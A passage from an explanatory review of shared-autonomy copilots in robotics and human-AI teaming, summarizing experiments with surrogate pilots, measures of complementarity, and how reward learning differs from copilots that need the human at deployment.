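Real people make other kinds of mistakes, so Schaff and Walter copied human players instead. They recorded 9 people playing Lunar Lander and 14 flying the simulated drone, then trained a neural network to predict what each person would do in a given state, a method called *behavioral cloning*. During training, the copilot flew with one clone at a time and switched to another at random, on average once every 1,000 steps. The people were novices and their clones performed even worse, but Schaff and Walter wanted the copilot to train on humanlike errors.

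They also trained copilots with a laggy pilot and a noisy pilot, and tested all three with every kind of pilot for 1,000 attempts. In Lunar Lander, the clones crashed in 99.6% of attempts without a copilot. The copilot trained with the clones cut this to 1.5%, the one trained with the noisy pilot to 48.1%, and the one trained with the laggy pilot only to 98.8%. On the drone, the clones crashed in 90.0% of attempts alone and 0.1% with the copilot trained with them.

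The copilot trained with the clones prevented crashes but did not help them land on target in Lunar Lander, which they did in 0.3% of attempts with or without it. The copilot trained with the noisy pilot raised the clones' success rate to 14.7%. It also raised the laggy pilot's success rate from 38.9% to 82.8%, while the copilot trained with the laggy pilot raised it only to 55.2%. Schaff and Walter suspect that the noisy pilot's random actions gave its copilot more varied experience. Training a copilot with a mixture of all three kinds of pilot brought little improvement and made the clones crash more often.

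Another weakness of clones is that they learn from states people reached without help, while a copilot takes the machine into states that are missing from the recordings. This happens most often early in training, when the copilot is trying out actions. If all the recorded players fell too fast, the clone has no example of what a person does when the lander is descending slowly, and it may predict a command that no person would send. The copilot reacts to that command, which can take the lander even further from the recorded states. More data would help, but collecting it takes up the human time that the clone was meant to save.

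### A surrogate that replays recorded commands

Sha and colleagues (2026) build a surrogate pilot that finds recorded moments similar to the present one and replays what the person did. This avoids relying on a network to predict commands in unfamiliar states. The recordings come from less than five minutes of a person teleoperating a real robot arm, and they can include failures.

Each recorded command gives a target position $p$ and orientation $q$ for the gripper, and how far open it should be, $c$. The surrogate compares the gripper's present configuration with the recorded ones using the distance

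$$d = w_1 \|p - p'\| + w_2\, \theta(q, q') + w_3\, |c - c'|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between two orientations, and the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are those that best predict the recorded commands. The surrogate picks one of the $k$ closest matches at random, favoring closer ones, which is why this is called a *k-nearest-neighbor* method. The comparison doesn't include the position of the nut, gear or peg.

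The surrogate replays an *action chunk* of 5 to 15 consecutive commands from a matching recording. If it picked a new match at every step, it could move forward with one recording and back with another. The real arm receives 15 commands a second, so a chunk lasts between a third of a second and one second.

The surrogate's commands stay close to ones that a person really gave, but five minutes of recordings can't cover everywhere the copilot might take the arm. Sha and colleagues therefore add random disturbances to the commands. At each step, they draw a random movement $\varepsilon_t$ and multiply it by a strength $m_t$ between 0 and 1:

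$$m_t = 0.8\, m_{t-1} + 0.2\, b_t$$

Here $b_t$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the strength starts at 0 and $b_t$ is 1 three times in a row, it rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. It fades gradually when $b_t$ is 0. The surrogate thus goes through steadier and shakier periods, though the direction of the disturbance still changes at every step.

The copilot learns to correct this surrogate in simulation. It receives 35 numbers, which include the gripper's position and velocity, its position relative to the parts, the pilot's command and the copilot's previous correction. The formula for its policy uses only the current observation, but the appendix specifies a network with two LSTM layers, so the trained copilot can also use earlier steps.

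Sha and colleagues train a separate copilot for each task, using PPO with 128 copies of the simulation. PPO needs a lot of fresh data, but this matters less here because no person has to supply it. The simulator can also check whether a part is in place, so nobody has to press a button. The copilot earns 30 points for completing the task and loses 50 for failing, with smaller penalties for pressing too hard, tilting the gripper, or making large or jerky corrections.

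To make the skill carry over to the real arm, the researchers first adjust the simulated controller, friction and weight distribution until simulated movements match real ones. During training, they vary the controller settings by up to 5% and add errors of about 2 millimeters to the measured positions of the parts. The copilot then works on the real arm with no further training, while a camera system tracks the parts. The parts fit together with less than a millimeter of clearance, so the arm also gives way slightly when it meets resistance.

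### How well the copilot helps unfamiliar pilots

Sha and colleagues tested the copilots with five simulated pilots, running 1,000 trials for each combination. One pilot was the nearest-neighbor surrogate, and another was a clone based on less than five minutes of teleoperation. The other three were an expert, a laggy version of the expert, and a noisy version.

The score is *task progression*, $1 - e/e_{\max}$, where $e$ is the remaining error and $e_{\max}$ is the largest error that counts. For gears and pegs, $e$ is the gripper's distance from the final position, up to 15 centimeters. For nut threading, $e$ is the rotation left to do, up to 90 degrees. A gripper that stops 1.5 centimeters short scores 0.90 even though the part isn't in place, so a score of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of trials succeeded.

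The table gives the results for nut threading, the hardest of the three tasks.

| Copilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Expert pilot | Cloned pilot | Nearest-neighbor pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Residual, trained with nearest-neighbor pilot | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Residual, trained with cloned pilot | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
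| Guided diffusion, expert data | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Guided diffusion, teleoperation data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The copilot trained with the nearest-neighbor pilot raised that pilot's progression from 0.16 to 0.81. The average remaining rotation fell from about 76 degrees to 17, with anything above 90 counted as 90. The same pilot's scores rose from 0.87 to 1.00 on gears and from 0.85 to 0.99 on pegs.

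The copilot was much less effective with the cloned pilot, reaching only 0.21 on nuts, and it slightly lowered the expert's score on pegs, from 0.99 to 0.93. Its good nut-threading results with the expert, laggy and noisy pilots are weaker evidence than they appear, because all three pilots learned from behavior that this copilot had helped to produce. Sha and colleagues trained the expert on 2,000 successful runs by the residual copilot system, and the laggy and noisy pilots are altered versions of that expert. The cloned pilot is the only unfamiliar pilot that did not learn from such behavior.

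Pilots scored lower with a copilot trained with the cloned pilot than with no copilot in all 15 combinations of task and pilot, including those where the clone itself was the pilot. Only the training pilot differed from the main method. Sha and colleagues suggest that the clone behaved badly once the copilot began exploring, so the pair rarely completed the task and the copilot learned to collect the smaller rewards that didn't require success.

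Guided diffusion instead uses a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into actions like those in its training data, and steers this process towards the pilot's command. The version trained on expert data scored between 0.24 and 0.34 on nuts with every pilot. This was worse than the expert's score of 0.61 alone, but it helped the cloned pilot more than the residual copilot did. It also beat the residual copilot with the cloned pilot on pegs, scoring 0.89 against 0.83. The version trained on ordinary teleoperation scored lower than using no copilot in all 15 combinations.

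### Does the surrogate have to resemble the person?

Schaff and Walter conclude that the training pilot must be "similar enough" to the pilots the copilot will meet. Their clones' crash rates support this, as does ORBIT's better performance for people whose signals resembled the recordings. But a copilot trained with the noisy pilot helped the laggy pilot more than one trained with the laggy pilot itself, so variety can matter more than a close match. Sha and colleagues' surrogate provides both similarity and variety by replaying human commands and disturbing them.

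Tests with simulated pilots can't settle which surrogate is best for people. Schaff and Walter's copilot trained with the clone improved the success rate of all 16 people in Lunar Lander, but they did not test the copilot trained with the noisy pilot on people, although it had done better in simulation. In Sha and colleagues' study, novices meshing real gears did better with the copilot trained with the nearest-neighbor pilot than with the one trained with the clone. This is more direct evidence, but it comes from a single task.

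An accurate model of how someone works alone may not describe how they act with help. Sha and colleagues' method assumes that it does, though they acknowledge that people may develop new strategies once a copilot is present. Their instructions encouraged this by telling participants to concentrate on coarse movements and leave small errors of position and angle to the copilot. They suggest updating the surrogate as people adapt. That would require recordings of people using a copilot, so the first copilot would still have to train with a surrogate based on unassisted work.

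## Does the team do better than the human or the agent alone?

A copilot can improve a human pilot's performance while the pair still performs worse than the copilot alone. To check for this, an experimenter has to test the pilot alone, the copilot alone, and the two together on the same task. Reddy and colleagues did this with simulated pilots and in both of their studies with people. Later studies often leave out the test of the copilot alone.

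Let $P$, $C$ and $T$ be the scores of the pilot alone, the copilot alone and the team. If $T > P$, the copilot has improved on the human. *Complementarity* is the stricter condition that $T > \max(P, C)$, meaning the team beats whichever member does better alone. If a person has to fly the drone anyway, comparing $T$ with $P$ is enough to decide whether to add a copilot. We also need $C$ to decide whether the drone needs a pilot at all.

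### What to measure, and in what order

The usual measures are success rate, crash rate, time taken and the workload that participants report. A team can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a lander that hovers until time runs out neither succeeds nor crashes, so a low crash rate may be partly due to caution rather than skill.

Completion times can mislead because researchers often average them over successful attempts only. If a copilot rescues difficult attempts that would otherwise have failed, those slow successes raise its average time and make it look slower than it is. Many studies measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration.

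If everyone played alone first and with the copilot second, some of the improvement would come from practice. Reddy and colleagues therefore *counterbalanced* the two conditions that involved a person, by having some participants start alone and others start with the copilot.

Suppose the copilot adds 20 points to the success rate and practice adds 10 points to whichever condition comes second. People who start alone will do 30 points better with the copilot, and people who start with the copilot will do only 10 points better with it. The average of the two differences is 20 points, the copilot's real effect. Averaging works only if people learn equally well in both conditions. Someone who starts with a copilot that keeps the lander upright may learn little about doing so unaided.

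### The 2018 results

The table gives the results for Lunar Lander with simulated pilots. The last row shows the results for a program that knew the landing site and flew without added lag or error.

| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (copilot alone) | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |
| Sensor pilot | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
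| Laggy pilot | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Noisy pilot | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% |
| Unimpaired pilot | 72.0% | Not tested | 3.0% | Not tested |

All three teams landed successfully more often than either member alone. The laggy pilot nearly doubled its solo success rate with the copilot's help. The sensor pilot gained little, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge. Each solo pilot flew 100 attempts, so a measured success rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The laggy pilot's improvement is well outside that margin, but the noisy pilot's is only just outside it.

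None of the teams crashed less often than the copilot alone, but the copilot alone made very few successful landings. In about 82% of its attempts, it neither succeeded nor crashed, which can mean that it landed in the wrong place or ran out of time. The same was true of 53% of attempts by the laggy pilot and copilot together, and 10% of attempts by the laggy pilot alone.

Compared with the copilot alone, the laggy pilot's team had 26.1 more successes and 3 more crashes per 100 attempts. The team is therefore the better choice unless a crash is more than about nine times as bad as a success is good. With the sensor pilot, the team had only 3.4 more successes but 49.4 more crashes per 100 attempts, so it would be worse by almost any standard.

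In the study with people, 12 participants practiced for 20 attempts and then played 30 with the copilot and 30 without it. Each participant had significantly more successes and significantly fewer crashes with the copilot. They tended to drop suddenly and then struggle to correct their course when playing alone, but came down smoothly with the copilot. According to Schaff and Walter, the assisted participants succeeded 30% to 80% of the time.

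Reddy and colleagues also compared each of the 12 human-copilot teams with the copilot alone. Every team succeeded significantly more often but also crashed significantly more often. As in simulation, the teams did better than both the human and the copilot alone on success, but not on safety. The original game was too hard for the participants, so the researchers strengthened the lander's legs against impact. The size of the benefit in the unmodified game is unknown.

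The perching study had only four participants, who made 20 attempts in each condition after just two practice attempts. They rarely reached the landing pad on their own but did so consistently with the copilot. Again, every team both succeeded and crashed more often than the copilot alone. A crash meant landing off the pad or flying out of bounds. Because the study is so small, Reddy and colleagues describe its evidence as mainly anecdotal.

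Because α was 1 during every key press, the copilot flew only when the person wasn't pressing a key. The perching result shows that a person and an agent can share a job by taking turns. It provides little evidence about whether a copilot can improve a person's commands as they come in.

### What beating the solo copilot shows

The solo copilot did badly largely because it didn't have the pilot's private information about where to land or point the camera, so it would have had to guess even if it flew perfectly. The team's better performance shows that this information is valuable and that some of it influenced the control of the craft, but not that the task requires a human to operate the controls.

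The unimpaired pilot in the table gives a better idea of what an agent could do with that information. This pilot is the program that Reddy and colleagues impaired to make the laggy and noisy pilots. It succeeded 2.5 times as often as the best team and crashed about a fifth as often as the team with the fewest crashes.

This suggests a fourth condition, in which the agent works alone but knows the goal. Neither 2018 study with human participants included it. It would have been easy to arrange in the perching task, which had only four possible objects. The pilot could have chosen one by pressing a button before takeoff, and a drone that knew the direction of each object could then have flown to the pad and turned the camera without the pilot's help.

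### When to state the goal and let the machine act

Suppose the machine receives the right goal with probability $c$ and then succeeds with probability $S$. If it always fails when it has the wrong goal, stating the goal is better than steering together when

$$c \times S > T$$

With the figures for the unimpaired pilot and the laggy pilot's team, $S$ is 0.72 and $T$ is 0.287, so $c$ has to be only about 0.4. On success rate alone, naming the landing site would be better even if the message got through less than half the time. (The two-pad example favored a known goal for the same reason.)

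But some goals are hard to specify in advance. The drone pilot who decides mid-flight to film the injured animals in a herd can't state the complete goal at the start, so $c$ could be close to zero. Steering lets the pilot change course based on what they see.

This is a good reason to keep the person steering, but the 2018 experiments don't test it, because their goals were easy to specify. A landing site is a coordinate, and there were only four perching targets. The experiments do show that a copilot can help without being given a list of goals.

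Users may also struggle to state a goal because they have no reliable way to communicate it. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) studied 30 healthy adults working in pairs. Each pair had ten minutes to get two simulated kitchen robots to bring both people the right food and drink. Participants gave commands through eye movements and EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They could reverse a wrong EEG choice by clenching their jaw.

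The study compared three ways of dividing the work. In assisted teleoperation, participants steered the robot's base with their eyes, looked at an object to select it, and used EEG to choose what to do with it. In the middle condition, which Douglas and colleagues call shared autonomy, participants chose a place and the robot drove there by itself, but they still selected objects and actions. In full automation, participants used EEG to choose a meal and a drink, and the robot did the rest.

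| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Average completion time | 482.5 s | 424.8 s | 151.1 s |
| Average interaction time | 249.5 s | 142.9 s | 17.1 s |

Full automation was much faster, and participants reported less workload and generally preferred it. It succeeded in two fewer trials than the middle condition, but that difference is far from statistically significant.

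Douglas and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the EEG decoder, which correctly identified which of two movements a person was imagining only 59% of the time in offline tests. Full automation relied on EEG to choose the items. In the middle condition, people first picked an object with their eyes, which limited the effect of decoding errors. Full automation might have done as well or better if it had also used eye movements to choose the items.

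Full automation also depended on a fixed menu and a fixed sequence of actions, so users couldn't ask for anything the designers had not anticipated. This illustrates the case for keeping the person involved when goals are open-ended. The study doesn't directly test copilots like those from 2018, because its robots learned to handle objects by imitating demonstrations, and users in the middle condition chose what the robot did next instead of steering alongside it.

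### Flying with a placebo

Schaff and Walter tested their residual copilot with 16 people in two versions of Lunar Lander and with 16 people in the simulated drone task. Each participant flew with the trained copilot and with a placebo that never changed a command. Participants knew them only as "copilot A" and "copilot B", in random order, so they weren't told when they were flying unassisted. They could practice alone and with each copilot before 20 test attempts.

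The placebo helps separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of believing that help is available. Participants may still have worked out which copilot did nothing, since they had already practiced alone. Even so, they rated the trained copilot as more consistent than the placebo, although the placebo never intervened. Schaff and Walter suggest that people unfamiliar with how the lander moves may have blamed the placebo for the lander's behavior.

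In ordinary Lunar Lander, the assisted participants succeeded in 90% of attempts on average, and every participant did significantly better than with the placebo. Every participant also improved significantly in the second version, where they had to fly to a target that could float anywhere on the screen. The copilot had not trained on that version and had no information about which of the two a person was playing.

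Schaff and Walter compare their 90% with the 30% to 80% from 2018, but caution that the games differed. Their players had continuous control of thrust, while the 2018 players had six discrete actions and a lander with strengthened legs, so the comparison can't show which copilot is better.

The results on the drone task were less clear-cut. Seven of the 16 participants had a significantly higher success rate with the copilot, and 11 had a significantly lower crash rate. With only 20 attempts per condition, the test could easily miss a modest improvement in any one person.

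These studies had no condition in which the copilot worked alone, so they show that the team did better than the human alone but not whether it also did better than the copilot alone. The team would probably have easily beaten the copilot on success, because this copilot's reward ignored the goal and it would have reached the target only by accident. The copilot alone might have been harder to beat on crashes, as it was in 2018.

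### Assembling parts with a real robot arm

In Sha and colleagues' 2026 study, 12 novices each used a real robot arm for one task, either meshing gears or inserting pegs, and four experienced operators used one to thread nuts. Participants alternated between direct and assisted control from trial to trial, which spreads the effects of practice more evenly than switching once halfway through. Unlike Schaff and Walter's participants, they were told which method they were using.

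Success rates were higher with the copilot in all three tasks. The causes of failure differed from one task to another:

| Task | Attempts per person with each method | Typical problem without the copilot | What the copilot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear meshing | 10 | Slight misalignment that was hard to see | Completed the insertion and made small rotations to align the teeth |
| Peg insertion | 8 | Poor grasps as well as failed insertions | Held the gripper centered above the peg until the operator grasped it |
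| Nut threading | 5 | Lost alignment or too little rotation | Kept the gripper aligned and amplified turns |

Sha and colleagues report that success at nut threading improved by up to 30%. Four people made five attempts with each method, for a total of 20 attempts per method. If the 30% refers to percentage points, it equals six more successful attempts.

The copilot generally reduced completion times as well, which Sha and colleagues attributed to fewer failed attempts and corrections. Participants reported lower workload on several of the NASA scales and were more satisfied. All of them were male students aged 20 to 30. Because novices and experienced operators did different tasks, the study can't show whether experience changes how much a copilot helps.

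The experiment with people also had no agent-alone condition, which matters more here. The operator had to put one nut on one bolt, and the copilot had trained specifically for that task. The operator knew very little about the goal that the copilot didn't, so an autonomous robot could in principle have done the whole job.

The copilot couldn't have worked alone, because it only corrects an operator's commands. The nearest substitute for an agent working alone is the expert pilot from the simulations, a program that can do the tasks without help.

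On the gear and peg tasks, the expert alone made almost as much progress as the nearest-neighbor pilot with its copilot. The team did clearly better only on the nut task, and a stronger autonomous program might have closed that gap.

### Brain-computer interface copilots

People who control a machine through brain signals have the most to gain from a copilot, because the signals are noisy. Lee, Kao and colleagues described such copilots in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* summarizes how their system works and what it achieved.

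A neural network extracts features from the user's EEG, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy measurements, uses them to estimate the intended movement. The system keeps adjusting this decoder during use. The copilot then helps carry out the movement.

In a test of cursor control, healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast with the copilot as without it, and a paralyzed participant hit them 3.9 times as fast. The paralyzed participant also used a robot arm to pick up and put down objects in sequence, a task they completed 93% of the time with the copilot but couldn't complete without it.

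These are large improvements on the human alone, although the largest come from one person. The ratios also depend on how slow each person was to begin with. By themselves, the figures don't show that the team does better than the agent alone, because they compare only assisted and unassisted control.

In the arm task, the participant couldn't succeed alone, so the 93% success rate depends on the copilot, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the participant contributed. Feeding the copilot random signals in place of the decoded ones could measure that. A collapse in the success rate would show that the participant's input is essential, while a small drop would show that the copilot does nearly everything by itself.

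The same limitation applies to the drone-landing results of Backman and colleagues, which also compare assisted people only with unassisted ones.

### How often human-AI teams are complementary

Researchers have tested complementarity, where the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone, much more often in tasks such as diagnosis and image classification than in shared autonomy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper calls improvement on the human alone "augmentation" and complementarity "synergy".

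The experiments used many different measures, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' $g$. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A $g$ of 0.5 means one group did better than the other by half a standard deviation.

On average, the combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better member by 0.23. In the typical experiment, then, the AI helped the person, but it would have been better still to use whichever of the two was stronger. The results varied widely around these averages:

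| Experiments | Team compared with the better member ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The team's success depended heavily on which member was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

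In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis that covers generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies. The result draws on 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. As in the earlier analysis, teams did better than humans alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better member alone (by 0.35).

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with humans alone also included the AI alone, a condition that many shared autonomy studies lack too. The automated process may also have made mistakes. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

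### Why continuous control may be different

Neither meta-analysis focused on shared control of a machine, so their negative averages don't contradict the 2018 results. For several reasons, a pilot and copilot might do better than a person taking advice from an AI.

In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each make a complete decision, and in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis the human had the final say. Such a team mostly has to choose between two finished answers. Suppose the human is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent. If the team is always right when both are right and always wrong when both are wrong, its accuracy is

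$$ha + q\,\big[h(1 - a) + a(1 - h)\big]$$

where $q$ is the probability of picking the right answer when only one of them has it. In the hotel review task, only one was right in about 48% of cases. The team's 69% accuracy implies that $q$ was about 0.60. Always accepting the AI's answer would have made $q$ about 0.69, so the people did worse by using their own judgment.

In the bird task, $q$ was about 0.86, while people who always kept their own answer would have had a $q$ of 0.61. These values are approximate because people and AI probably find some of the same cases hard. They still show that complementarity in a decision task requires the person to tell who is right more reliably than they would by always trusting the better member.

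A machine's controls often allow part of the human's action to be combined with part of the agent's, producing an action that neither proposed. A lander can take its steering from the human and its engine setting from the agent. A robot arm can follow the human's movement across the table while the agent corrects the tilt of the gripper. If the two contributions don't conflict, the team doesn't have to choose one member's entire action over the other's.

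Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for creation tasks, in which a person can supply the idea for a picture and the AI can fill in routine detail. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but with so few results the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

The 2026 analysis found that teams with some division of labor performed better relative to their stronger member. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

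Shared autonomy also divides information differently from image classification, where a person and an AI judge the same picture and much of what they know overlaps. In shared autonomy, only the pilot knows the goal, which makes it much easier for the team to succeed more often than either would alone.

Timing may also help. A pilot who presses the wrong key sees the lander drift and can correct it a moment later, while a wrong classification is final. But a pilot can't examine 50 adjustments a second the way someone reading a diagnosis can stop to question the AI's advice. If the copilot has misunderstood the goal, the pilot may notice only once the machine is heading the wrong way.

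Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks. Researchers turn to shared autonomy when the human and the agent both struggle alone, which leaves the team plenty of room to do better. The 2024 meta-analysis needed scores for each member alone and left out tasks that one of them can't do without the other, like the paralyzed participant's robot-arm task.

A direct test would use one copilot in two ways on the same task. In one condition, it would suggest each maneuver for the pilot to accept or reject. In the other, it would adjust the pilot's commands as they came in. The test would also include the pilot alone, the copilot alone, and the copilot alone with the goal supplied. Comparing the results would show how much of the benefit comes from sharing the controls and how much from the pilot's knowledge of where to go.

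## Why can the human leave in reward learning but not here?

In *reward learning*, a person trains an agent through feedback, comparisons or demonstrations, and the agent can then work without that person. In shared autonomy, a pilot may also give feedback during training, but has to keep steering afterwards because of limits on what the agent can observe once it is in use.

### How a person's knowledge gets into the agent

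The simplest kind of reward learning uses evaluative feedback. A person watches the agent and signals whether its latest behavior was good or bad. The best-known method is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", and Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended it to agents that see only a screen image. Their neural network $\hat{H}(s, a)$ predicts how the trainer would rate action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

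$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s, a)$$

Feedback always arrives after the action it judges. Someone judging a throw in a bowling game waits to see how many pins fall, so the software applies each signal to the actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. It also stores the signals and learns from them repeatedly.

Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game *Bowling*, giving about 1,000 signals. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. The comparison is rough because the trainers had played only two games each. Still, an agent can plausibly overtake its trainer when a throw is easier to judge than to make. The finished network needs only the screen and a possible action as input, so the agent can keep playing after the trainer leaves.

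People can also compare two pieces of behavior. In the method of Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a person watches two short clips of the agent, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and picks the better one. The software looks for a reward function $\hat{r}$ that makes the person's choices likely, usually under the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat{r}(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat{r}(\sigma^2)}}$$

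Here $\hat{r}(\sigma)$ is the total reward over a clip. If the totals are 3 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on $\hat{r}$ while the person compares more clips. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the clips last one or two seconds, and the software chooses the pairs for which several copies of its model give the most different predictions.

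*Inverse reinforcement learning* has the same aim but starts from demonstrations. It searches for a reward function that would explain the person's actions. Behavioral cloning copies the actions without learning a reward. Both need someone who can already do the task, and Warnell and colleagues note that the demonstrator's performance typically limits the agent's.

Comparisons are now the most widely used of these. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and its variants as part of the dominant way to train general AI assistants. Developers adjust a language model already trained on large amounts of text towards the responses that paid annotators prefer.

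Research on the method continues in robotics. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out that people judge whole stretches of behavior, while most algorithms rely on estimated rewards for single steps, which can be unreliable. Their method updates the policy using whole segments, and it outperformed existing methods on simulated robot tasks. *SP3O* (2026) uses comparisons to estimate how much better one segment is than another, and updates the policy directly, without a reward model.

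Annotators can leave when training ends, whether their knowledge ends up in a reward model or in the policy itself. They teach standards that apply across conversations, such as what makes an answer clear. A chat assistant still needs a user to type a request, because the request is different each time.

### The value of the human at deployment

Reddy and colleagues make much the same distinction. They argue that reward learning suits agents that have access to all the information relevant to the task, including the goal. These agents may start without a reward function, or may learn faster with human guidance. A shared autonomy agent can't observe the user's private information, so it will always need the user's input.

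How much it needs that input can be expressed as a number. The measure below is an addition to Reddy and colleagues' argument and does not come from their paper. It compares the best policy that receives the pilot's input $u$ with the best policy that doesn't:

$$V_{\text{human}} = \max_{\pi} J\big(\pi(a \mid s, u)\big) - \max_{\pi} J\big(\pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

$J$ is the expected return at deployment, when the system is used after training. The difference is the *value of the human at deployment*. It can't be negative, because a policy that receives $u$ can always ignore it.

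In the earlier example with two landing pads, the pilot's signal is correct 80% of the time and the copilot lands where it aims 95% of the time. If the pilot is equally likely to want either pad on each attempt, the best success rate is 0.76 with the signal and 0.475 without it, so the value of the human is 0.285. If the pilot always wants the same pad and the copilot has learned which one, the best success rate is 0.95 with or without the signal, so the value is zero. The table adds two cases in between.

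| How often the pilot wants the left pad | Best without the signal | Best with one signal | Value of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.76 | 0.285 |
| 70% | 0.665 | 0.76 | 0.095 |
| 90% | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

At 90%, the value is zero even though the pilot still knows something that the copilot doesn't. A "right" signal is now more likely to be a mistake (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) than a real request (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), so the best policy always flies left. That policy does well on average but fails every pilot who wants the right pad. Three independent signals per attempt would raise the value to about 0.04, because three "right" signals in a row would outweigh the copilot's expectation.

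The measure includes only the value of the person's information, because in both terms the agent chooses the best action it can. Real copilots don't always do this, so the person's skill may also be a reason to keep them. The 2018 results reflect both the pilot's information and the pilot's skill, because those copilots were far from ideal and often let the pilot's own actions through.

### Preferences that last longer than one attempt

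Some of a user's private information stays the same from one attempt to the next. In *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), a robot's reward is a weighted combination of several objectives, and the weights vary between users, since one might care most about speed and another about safety. The software infers a user's weights from their comparisons of examples of the robot's behavior, and allows for inconsistent answers. In human evaluation, comparing groups of examples was 17.8% more effective than comparing pairs.

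Once the robot has learned the weights, the user can stop answering questions until their preferences change. Each new user also has to answer questions, but only briefly.

The same thing would happen with the landing pads if each pilot always wanted the same pad. After three signals on the first attempt, the copilot could fly the pilot's later attempts with no further input and succeed 85% of the time. The human would matter less with each attempt. If the pilot instead chose what to film during the flight, no amount of earlier feedback could replace them.

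### Takeovers that become rarer

A person can also teach by taking control, which makes the training look much like shared autonomy. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a supervisor watched a simulated car during training and took over with a steering wheel whenever it did something risky or inefficient.

At each takeover, the software records the supervisor's action with a value of 1 and the action the car would have taken with a value of −1. An update similar to Q-learning, but without a reward, then spreads these values to earlier moments. The car therefore learns to act like the supervisor and to avoid situations that lead to a takeover.

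This stage lasted 50,000 steps, or about an hour, and the person supplied 15,000 of the actions. The person took over less often as the car improved. By the end, the car reached its destination in 83% of test drives.

The person then left, and the car trained for another 950,000 steps using an ordinary reward for making progress, arriving and avoiding collisions. It kept the policy learned from the supervisor and improved a copy of it through trial and error. At each step, it used the copy only if it was sufficiently confident that the copy's action was better. If the two actions have estimated returns $Q_r$ (the copy) and $Q_g$ (the supervised policy), with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, this confidence is

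$$P(Q_r > Q_g) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{Q_g - Q_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Li and colleagues required a confidence above 85%. To take invented numbers, suppose the estimates are 10 and 8, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2. The confidence is 79%, so the car sticks with what it learned from the supervisor. If the copy's estimate rises to 11, the confidence is 88% and the car switches.

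After this stage, the car succeeded in 91% of test drives, and its collisions per drive had fallen from 0.31 to 0.16. It had about 176 collisions during training, while the same basic algorithm without human guidance had around 7,440 and reached only 77% success.

The supervisor could leave because the car already observed everything that determined where it should go. Its input included its own motion, 240 distance measurements and the positions of the upcoming checkpoints and the destination. The supervisor added skill and a sense of what is dangerous, both of which the car could learn in training. If the supervisor had been choosing the destination by nudging the wheel, the car would have had to guess where to go once the nudges stopped.

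A person's skill might still have been useful. In the recordings Li and colleagues used for comparison, human drivers reached the destination in 97% of drives, although they had more collisions per drive than the final car.

### Training an autonomous robot with a copilot's help

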